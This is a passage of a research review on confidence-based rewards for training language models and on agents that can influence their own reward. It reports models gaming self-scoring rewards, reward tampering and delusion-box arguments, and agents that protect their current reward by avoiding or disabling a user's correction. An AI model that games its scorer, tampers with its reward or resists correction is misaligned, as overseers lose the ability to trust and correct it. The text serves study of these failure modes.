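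A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. The reward contains no information about arithmetic, so the model presumably already had most of the skill and learned to write usable answers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which version of the model should compute the self-certainty score. When a frozen copy of the original model computed it, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model scored itself. However, a model that scores itself can also raise its reward by changing the scorer, which is close to reward tampering.

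### Majority vote

Confidence can also mean agreement between several answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct:

r = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly on the test questions, without the answers, raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly.

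The gains were largest on easy problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Before this training, the model had done worse on the easiest problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), so something other than mathematical ability was probably lowering its score on the easy ones. Training also shortened its answers to the easiest problems from about 2,340 tokens to 620.

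On AIME 2024, the majority vote was right for only 37% of the questions at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. To see how this can happen, suppose 10 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 3 are correct, and the other 51 are scattered over different wrong numbers. The 51 scattered answers correctly get 0. Only the other 13 get the wrong reward, so about 80% of the rewards are correct.

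Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works despite bad labels. But in the example, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer and the three correct answers get none, so training on this question would push the model towards a mistake. Reward accuracy can be high simply because most answers are wrong and get no reward.

### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, March 2026) examines what these rewards do over longer training. The team, which included several of TTRL's authors, argues that these rewards all sharpen the model, making the answers it already favours more probable without adding new information.

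Their analysis starts from the best policy for a reward r when there is a penalty for moving away from the current policy π:

π′(y) = π(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a complete response, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the majority-vote reward and β = 1, each round multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e, about 2.72, before rescaling. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time.

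| Round | Majority answer | Other answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 92% in two rounds if the majority answer is right, and falls from 40% to 8% if it is wrong. Even a split of 51 to 49 becomes 99.4 to 0.6 after five rounds.

He and colleagues' theorem states that the majority answer's share converges to 100%. The model can still reach that answer by different lines of reasoning, in the same proportions as before. The theorem makes two assumptions:

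- The majority answer to the question never changes during training.
- Every update increases that answer's share.

He and colleagues report that experiments support both assumptions, but the second assumption isn't enough to guarantee that the share reaches 100%. For example, a share that goes from 60% to 65%, 67.5% and 68.75%, with each gain half the previous one, keeps rising but never passes 70%. The theorem also gives a rate of convergence, e^(−1/β). This rate fits full updates like those in the table, whereas real training moves only part of the way each time.

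The first assumption matters more. If no majority answer changed, the trained model could not become more accurate than the original model's votes. But in one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial votes, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions. This is probably because training on one question also changes the answers to others, an effect left out when each question is analyzed separately.

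### Five rewards and three kinds of collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition questions. At first, the model did at least as well with the majority-vote reward as with a reward based on correct answers. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

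They also compared five rewards, with separately tuned settings for each.

| Reward | What scores highly | How it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over the vocabulary | Repetition |
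| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

A reward based on the product of an answer's token probabilities favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, but one of 100 tokens has a probability of only 0.00003.

Averaging over the tokens removes that advantage but gives one to repetitive answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is −0.22. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.12, even though the repetition adds nothing to the answer.

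### Small datasets

To see what happens on individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

They then trained the model on six other problems, again one at a time, where the most confident answer was usually wrong. Each time, the model learned to answer two unseen problems correctly, the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment. The model was already inclined towards the correct answers to those two, and becoming more decisive in general was probably enough, so the result doesn't show that training on mistakes teaches mathematics.

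With 32 or 128 training problems, accuracy held up for all 600 training steps, but with 512 or more, the model collapsed. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and again the model collapsed with 512 but not with 32. They suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. Training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32, measured by KL divergence.

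This makes test-time training, as in TTRL, a comparatively safe use. When He and colleagues trained the model on just the 40 questions of the AMC 2023 competition, it improved on those questions and on AIME 2024 without collapsing.

Training on just 32 problems improved the model's results on other tests even though almost all the majority votes were wrong, so correct labels can't explain the gains. He et al. cite an account in which the early gains come from learning the right output format, and the later losses come from suppressing words such as "however" and "because", which the model uses to connect its reasoning but is often unsure about. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examined these effects for self-certainty and the two entropy rewards.

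### Using the collapse as a test

Models differ in how many training steps they take to collapse. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. Measuring the collapse steps used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on correct answers.

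This could help a developer choose which model to train. However, with the settings that used the least compute, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between these two groups. He and colleagues also write that the test needs no correct answers. The training needs none, but by their definition, checking whether a reward is correct requires comparing it with the true answer.

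### R-Zero and self-verification

Labels can become less reliable when a system writes its own questions. In R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model writes questions and another answers them and learns from a majority vote. According to He and colleagues, the question writer gets the most reward when the other model is about 50% confident, so it learns to write questions at the edge of that model's ability.

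A vote is also least informative on those questions. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model answers it nine times. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. At 60% the majority is right 73% of the time, and at 50% it is right only half the time. The self-made labels should therefore become less accurate each round as the question writer improves. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the question writer a few human-written examples and adds human-written questions to the training set.

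Another approach, which He and colleagues tried on the puzzle Countdown, is to have the model check its own answers. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct, and that judgement was the reward.

Both models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, became more accurate with this reward than with trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the smaller model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned only with one of the two checking prompts.

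He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. In this experiment, though, the checker is a language model that can make mistakes, unlike the Python interpreter in Absolute Zero. The results are encouraging for tasks where checking is much easier than solving, but Countdown is an extreme example of such a task.

### Programming

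Majority voting is harder with programs than with numerical answers, since two correct programs can look completely different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested only rewards based on token probabilities in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (June 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. Two of them had also worked on Intuitor.

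Confidence rewards looked good early in training. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on token-level entropy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while one trained with real test cases reached 15.4% after 100. Performance then stalled or got worse under each of the four confidence rewards. The model trained on self-certainty fell the furthest, to 9.3% by step 200, although self-certainty had been one of the slowest to decline in He and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

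| Measure | Start of training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test cases, step 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length (tokens) | About 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

He and colleagues had suggested that averaging over an answer's length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. All four rewards in this study used such an average, but the answers still shrank by more than 85%. One explanation is that long reasoning contains more points where the model is unsure, so removing it raises the average.

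Jin and colleagues also trained a model on self-certainty as a warm-up before switching to real test cases, but this gave no significant improvement over using test cases from the start. They recommend working to obtain real tests, or stopping confidence training early.

### Combining two signals

In *Two is better than one* (May 2026), Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues proposed a fix that rewards agreement and self-certainty together. The agreement reward for an answer is the share of sampled answers that match it, so a minority answer still earns some reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticises the simple majority vote for discarding every answer except the most common one.

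Joarder and colleagues put the two rewards on the same scale by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then combine them with equal weights:

A = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × self-certainty

An answer that is one standard deviation above average on agreement and one below on self-certainty gets 0. The model therefore gains less from exploiting one signal when doing so lowers the other.

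The two signals failed in different ways when used alone. With self-certainty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from about 990 tokens to 100. With agreement, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, as the model wrote longer and longer texts that ended in the same few answers. With both signals, accuracy held up longer but still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

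Joarder and colleagues therefore added a second safeguard, KL-Cov. Some tokens are already very likely and appear in highly rewarded answers, so training quickly makes them almost certain. KL-Cov finds the 2% of tokens where this effect is strongest and penalises changes in their probability. The table gives the final GSM8K score as a percentage of the best score during training.

| Model and training length | Intuitor | Both signals with KL-Cov | Correct answers |
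| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 340 steps | 0% | 88.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 340 steps | 0% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 240 steps | 0% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 200 steps | 80.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |

This is a large improvement in stability. The results for Intuitor also show that letting the current model score itself doesn't prevent collapse, even if it prevents the trick with the extra solved problem. But each figure comes from a single run, and 340 steps may be too few to see a later collapse, since He and colleagues' most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps before it failed.

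The repair also can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives both often and with high confidence, because both signals reward it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this case by checking answers with an external tool, which can reject a common wrong answer before training reinforces it.

### Selecting which comparisons to trust

The October repair, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), keeps self-certainty as the only signal but uses it more selectively. In the paper's experiments, rewarding only the most confident 10% of tokens gave fast gains followed by a steep decline, while rewarding only the least confident 10% preserved more of the early improvement.

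Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least confident and averages the self-certainty in several windows along that ranking. It then holds two votes:

1. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in enough of the windows.
2. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same question, and 0 otherwise.

With eight answers, for example, a winner has to beat at least six of the other seven. SIF ignores answers that are too short to compare, and it skips a question if all the answers get the same reward. A high average alone is no longer enough, because a few extremely confident passages can't make up for many uncertain ones.

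Lu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests. The table shows the final model for SIF and the checkpoint that did best in validation for every other trained model.

| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
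| Majority vote (TTRL) | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| SIF | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| Correct answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models, but lost to the majority vote on Llama. On both Qwen models it also beat training on correct answers, which is surprising for a reward that doesn't use them. Either the supervised training had room for improvement, or much of the gain came from changes that don't require knowing the right answers, such as a better answering style.

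### Preset rules or learned trust

Neither repair lets the model learn which signal to use. Joarder and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 without testing other values, and they also chose the 2% cut-off in advance. Lu and colleagues chose the number of windows, the number needed to win a comparison and the three-quarters threshold. The model's confidence changes during training, but the rules for turning it into a reward stay the same. If agreement became misleading on one type of problem, Joarder and colleagues' method would not reduce the weight on agreement.

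Researchers have gone further in using confidence to trigger actions. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that respond to their own uncertainty. Some call a tool, such as a search engine, whenever their uncertainty passes a preset threshold. Others learn through training when to call a tool or ask the user a question.

An outer loop could adjust the two weights in Joarder and colleagues' formula, much as Nguyen and Nguyen's network adjusts the weight on curiosity, but it would need a criterion for choosing them. If the criterion were the model's own confidence, the outer loop would favour whichever weights made the model most confident, and the sharpening problem would return. If it were accuracy on problems with known answers, the system could learn when agreement or self-certainty is a good guide to correctness, but training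 would then require labels. A small set of labelled problems might be enough, since there are only two weights to choose.

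## Agents that can influence the reward they learn

A language model that scores its own answers can raise its reward by changing the scorer. Whether other agents can do this depends on when their reward function changes. In the hungry-thirsty world, each agent kept one reward function for its whole lifetime, and the search compared reward functions only after those lifetimes ended, so no agent could change the function it was learning from. The main risk in this arrangement is that the search picks a reward function that serves the outer criterion in training but not elsewhere.

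The risks are different when the reward keeps changing while the agent acts. A household robot might start out unsure what its owner wants and update its reward after each of the owner's comments. Its actions affect which comments it hears, so it could steer the updates towards a reward that is easy to earn, or avoid hearing comments at all.

### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They describe the learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability, based on the agent's complete history h of actions and observations. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value:

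value = average over histories h of [Σ P(R | h) × R(h)]

In this formula, the agent's actions affect both R(h), the score under a given reward function, and P(R | h), which determines the reward function that applies.

Suppose an agent can ask either of two supervisors what to do, and the first answer fixes its reward. It knows Ana will name a task worth 10 and Ben will name a task worth 2. The value of asking Ana is therefore 10 and the value of asking Ben is 2, so the agent asks Ana. Now suppose Ana has misread the project plan and there is a 95% chance Ben is right. The two values don't change, because the formula includes the answer the agent receives but not the probability that the answer is correct.

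The result is different if the reward depends on which task the project needs, because the agent can't change that. Ana's task is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average and Ben's 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent does Ben's task. It has no reason to ask anyone, because it already knows both answers. The payoffs still affect its choice, and if it were less than about 83% confident that the project needs Ben's task, it would do Ana's.

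The agent whose reward depends on the answer will even give up points to get the easier reward. If it loses 3 points by asking Ana, it still asks her, because it ends up with 7 points instead of the 2 it would get by asking Ben. But asking Ana leaves it 3 points worse off under either reward function. An agent rewarded for Ana's task could have had 10 points instead of 7 by asking Ben and doing Ana's task anyway, and an agent rewarded for Ben's task could have had 2 instead of −1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

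### Riggable and influenceable learning

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over environments μ

A weaker condition concerns only the average. After a history h, the agent's average reward function is

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R

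The process is unriggable if, at every point in the agent's history, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Otherwise it is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final.

| What the child believes about the parents | Riggable | Influenceable |
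| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |

When the parents' answers are independent, each parent has a 50% chance of naming either career, so the child's choice of parent doesn't change the average. But if the parents would disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world determines it.

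The definitions imply that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. Every unriggable process has the same average reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable process, although the uninfluenceable one may need a larger set of imagined environments. An agent that maximises expected reward has the same best policies under both processes.

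The matching process can be very odd. For the parents with independent answers, one version gives the child the reward 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both parents would say banker, and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor if they would disagree. After the mother says banker, the father is still equally likely to say banker or doctor, so the two formulas average to the banker reward. But this version penalises the child for choosing medicine when both parents recommend banking, which no parent would want.

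The theorem therefore doesn't make unriggable learning safe. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a chess program tosses a coin to decide which side it plays, and normally gets its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 when its own side loses. Either way, white and black each have a 50% chance of being the side it needs to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps.

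Unriggable learning does rule out the wasted fee, because the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the candidate rewards makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process can therefore look harmless with one set of payoffs and fail with another. These theorems assume an ideal agent that knows all the relevant probabilities and maximises the value formula.

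### The parents in a grid world

Armstrong and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would learn the same behaviour. In their 4-by-3 grid, the father is one step west of the agent, the mother two steps east, money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until the agent asks a parent, it counts each reward at half its value.

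They trained agents with Q-learning, repeating each setup 1,000 times. For comparison, they also trained counterfactual agents, whose reward is always the one the mother would name. They defined the mother's answer as the correct one. The table gives each policy the ordinary agents learned and its value.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Value by its own count | Correct value | Counterfactual agent |
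| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer that is already certain, because its reward counts as settled only once she has spoken. In the second, either parent would say doctor, so the agent avoids both and keeps its half-share of the banker's reward. In the third, the unriggable case, the agent loses more than half the correct value by asking whichever parent is nearer.

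The experiment shows that trial and error can produce these failures without sophisticated planning. It doesn't show how common they would be, because Armstrong and colleagues designed the grid with these failures in mind and each agent had only 36 possible states.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if it uses the reward that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. The counterfactual agent is one example, and its default in the grid was to walk east to the mother. Another example begins with an instruction to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write in the envelope itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written had the agent stayed switched off, the agent gains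 nothing by writing in the envelope.

The repair makes later corrections harder. Suppose a robot's default is to stay in its charger, and its owner adds a penalty for breakages after it smashes a vase. The owner would never have added that penalty if the robot had stayed in its charger, so the counterfactual agent may ignore it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

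### Tampering with the reward function

An agent may also be able to change its reward without using the learning process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A program that rewrites its own scoring code tampers with the function, while a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear at its destination tampers with the inputs. The paper does not count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward but leaves the scoring process alone.

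One of their examples is a grid with rocks and diamonds that the agent can push into a goal area. Its reward is

r = θ_diamond × diamonds in the area + θ_rock × rocks in the area

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At first, the settings wrongly reward rocks. They change to the intended values if the agent crosses the square where the user stands, but the agent can also flip them itself by standing on two other squares. A standard agent sets both to 1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

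Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with cause-and-effect diagrams. If no path leads from the agent's actions through the reward settings to the reward it is maximising, the agent has no incentive to change those settings. If there is such a path, the agent might have an incentive. These conclusions hold only if the diagram is right.

### Judging plans by the current reward

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2007 paper by Schmidhuber, is to judge every plan by the reward function in force when the agent makes the plan. If θₜ stands for the settings at time t, the agent's objective changes from the first of these sums to the second:

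standard: Σ R(stateₜ; θₜ)

current reward: Σ R(stateₜ; θ_now)

A plan to rewrite the function so that it always returns the maximum now scores badly, because its results are evaluated with the current function and the plan produces no diamonds.

A correction may still change the reward that such an agent pursues. For example, the agent might push rocks into the area, receive a correction and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Designers can let the agent take such changes into account when it plans, or make it plan as if its current reward would guide all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues work out what each agent would do in the grid. The figures below assume one diamond and two rocks.

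| Agent | Behaviour | Reward it receives | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Sets both values to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current reward, expects changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current reward, ignores changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

An agent that expects changes protects its present reward, because it would stop collecting rocks if corrected. This protection is useful against accidental changes but harmful if the present reward is wrong. An agent that ignores future changes neither resists nor seeks correction. It ends up with the diamond because its route takes it past the user. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would presumably keep collecting rocks.

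The learning algorithm may determine which of these two applies, without the designer noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore changes to the reward, while some forms of SARSA, a related algorithm, take them into account. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, whereas SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, which a change to the reward can affect.

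LIRPG, which trains its reward network alongside the policy, is close to current-reward planning. Each policy update uses rewards from the current network, so the policy gets no direct credit for behaviour that would make the network output higher rewards later.

The guarantee for agents that ignore changes to their reward function requires that the function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score the state of the world, not its own future settings. The first condition fails if other people can read the function, since an agent might then change its reward to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues left testing these designs in trained agents to later work.

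### Agents that control their own inputs

Fixing the reward function doesn't protect the information it receives, so input tampering can happen in either arrangement. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a delusion box, a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses and that the agent can rewrite at every step. They ask what four idealised agents would do with it:

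- An agent that maximises reward sets the reward signal to its maximum.
- An agent with a goal defined by its observations produces the observations that count as success.
- An agent that tries to predict its inputs makes them perfectly predictable.
- An agent that tries to gain knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

If the reward maximiser expects an average reward of r̄ per step without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 67%.

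Ring and Orseau conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general AI. But their agent seeks inputs it can't predict, and they assume its world contains no true randomness. In a world with a noisy television, every frame of static would count as new knowledge under the same definition, so the agent would probably watch it. An agent that avoids the delusion box also won't necessarily do anything people want.

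Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. A reward maximiser with the box can get full reward for as long as its program stays intact, so its only remaining task is to protect that program. They argue this for a simplified case in which the agent's program can change into only one other program. They present their claims as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and their agents are idealised ones that no computer could run.

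*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a different solution, calculating the score from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw inputs. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, its model still represents the goal area as empty, so its score doesn't rise. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one would have more basic problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

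Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must be able to interpret the model's representations correctly. If an agent stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order so that the same belief is stored as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

In two experiments from 2026, trained systems exploited a scorer they could influence. Metoyer's agents used an action that reset their needs, which let them control the inputs to their reward function while the function itself stayed the same. He and colleagues' self-checking model exploited its scorer in Countdown. Neither result required a plan to tamper, because training reinforced whatever raised the score. The experiments therefore support the general worry about scorers that a system can influence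 more than the specific claim that a capable agent would seek one out.

### When a fixed reward stops matching the criterion

An outer loop can evaluate a reward only by what happens in the environments it runs. Suppose the criterion is the energy an agent gains over its life, and everything sweet in the training world is nourishing. A reward for sweetness and a reward for energy then favour the same foods. The sweetness reward may even score higher, because the agent tastes sweetness at once while energy takes time to register, much as rewarding drinks helped agents in the hungry-thirsty world. If the agent later moves to a world with artificial sweeteners, it will learn to eat them even though they provide no energy.

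The agent's learning algorithm works as intended, and the agent hasn't manipulated anything. Nothing corrects the mistake during the agent's lifetime, because the outer loop isn't running. The same would be true of the architecture Dupoux and colleagues propose, in which the part that directs learning stays fixed during a lifetime and the fitness function measures the result only at the end.

They call the resulting risk "alignment hacking" and compare it to what happens in animals. Animals' everyday behaviour often follows stand-ins for reproduction, such as exploration and play, which usually serve reproduction indirectly. In addiction, the stand-in no longer does so, and an animal can keep raising the internal signal while its chances of surviving and reproducing fall.

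Addiction also shows that keeping the outer loop out of an agent's reach isn't enough to stop the agent from triggering its own reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the reward centre of their brains, and soon neglected food and sleep. The rats couldn't influence the evolutionary process that had shaped their reward system, but they could still trigger that system directly.

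These analogies show that a reward shaped by an outer loop can diverge from the loop's criterion, but not how often this would happen in machines. People can rerun an outer loop with new environments when they notice a problem, which evolution can't do within one animal's life. But a software update can change an artificial agent's environment overnight.

### Objectives that training doesn't specify

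A trained policy may not pursue the criterion even if the reward always matches it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the base optimiser, which is the algorithm that trains a network, from a mesa-optimiser, which is a trained network that itself searches for plans that score well on some internal objective. Most networks are not mesa-optimisers. An image classifier, for example, is trained by an optimiser but doesn't search for anything itself.

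If a network runs such a search, its objective may differ from the one that training optimised. In a glossary for the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, such a network is pseudo-aligned if it appears aligned on the training data but isn't robustly aligned. The maze agent that learned to head for the top right corner would be an example if it planned its routes with that corner as the goal.

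When the reward is itself learned, there are two places where such a gap can open:

outer criterion → learned reward → objective of the trained policy

In the sweetener example, the gap is at the first arrow, because the policy pursues a reward that no longer tracks energy. In the maze example, the gap is at the second arrow. The outer loop's score depends on both steps together, so a good score in training doesn't show that either step would work in other environments.

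Mesa-optimisation also limits the tampering results, because safety properties of the base optimiser may not carry over to a mesa-optimiser. Everitt and colleagues say that they deal only with the objective given to the training process. A designer could remove every incentive to tamper from that objective and still end up with a network that has a different objective and an incentive to tamper. This argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often trained networks have objectives of their own.

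### Why an agent might not pursue its reward

A common reply to the delusion box is that reward trains an agent but doesn't automatically become what the agent wants. *Reward Function Design* points out that an agent that plans with a learned value function uses that function to compare plans, and receives the reward only after it acts. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding, because they expect to dislike the life that follows. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their reward to agree with their values.

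This is a good objection to any argument that an agent will seize control of its reward simply because training maximises reward. Ring and Orseau's agents maximise reward by definition and have already explored enough to know about the delusion box. A trained agent that has never tampered with its reward may have no estimate of how rewarding tampering would be, or a low estimate based on similar actions that went badly.

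The protection weakens as the agent explores. Armstrong and colleagues' agents took random actions 10% of the time, which gave them many chances to discover that avoiding both parents led to high reward. If an agent tries tampering during training and receives a high reward, its estimate of the value of tampering will rise. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would assign a high value to successful tampering, so the protection depends on the value function underestimating the reward from tampering.

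A value function that leads an agent to avoid a tempting drug can also lead it to resist a change that the designer wants to make. If an agent's values favour collecting rocks, it may favour a plan to stop the user from correcting its reward, for the same reason that someone trying to stay sober favours taking disulfiram. The reward function can penalise the plan afterwards, but by then the agent may already have disabled the correction.

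## Which signals should stay fixed: the competing proposals

An agent that can change its reward through learning may spoil it, but any mistake in a fixed reward is permanent. Five proposals since 2022 address this problem differently. All five are about how to build future systems, so most of the evidence for them comes from animals, people and simpler programs.

### Drives that learning can't change

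LeCun (2022) proposed an agent that minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. One part of this cost, the intrinsic cost, consists of hard-wired drives that never change. The other part, the critic, is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the intrinsic cost as immediate discomfort, for example from damage to the agent or from breaking a hard-coded rule.

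The agent uses a world model to imagine the results of several plans and picks the cheapest. In the simplest case,

cost of a plan = intrinsic cost of each imagined state + critic's estimate of the cost after the last one

Suppose a robot can take two routes to a room. The short one passes a hot pipe and has intrinsic costs of 0, 3 and 0, while the long one has an intrinsic cost of 0.2 at each of its three steps. If the critic predicts a further cost of 0.5 in the room, the totals are 3.5 and 1.1, so the robot takes the long route. If its battery then runs low in the room and the further cost turns out to be 4, the critic raises its estimate, but the intrinsic cost of a low battery stays the same.

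LeCun argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a paper from the same year, that an intrinsic cost that could learn might let the agent's behaviour collapse or drift in a bad direction, much as language models collapsed when they trained on their own confidence. Steve Byrnes quotes the relevant passages in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

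The intrinsic cost is not entirely fixed, because in the paper's design another module, the configurator, can adjust it to produce different behaviour at different times. For example, if the configurator halves the weight on pain during a rescue, the formula for pain stays the same but the agent's objective changes. If the configurator learns, part of the objective is learned too.

### What should the fixed part contain?

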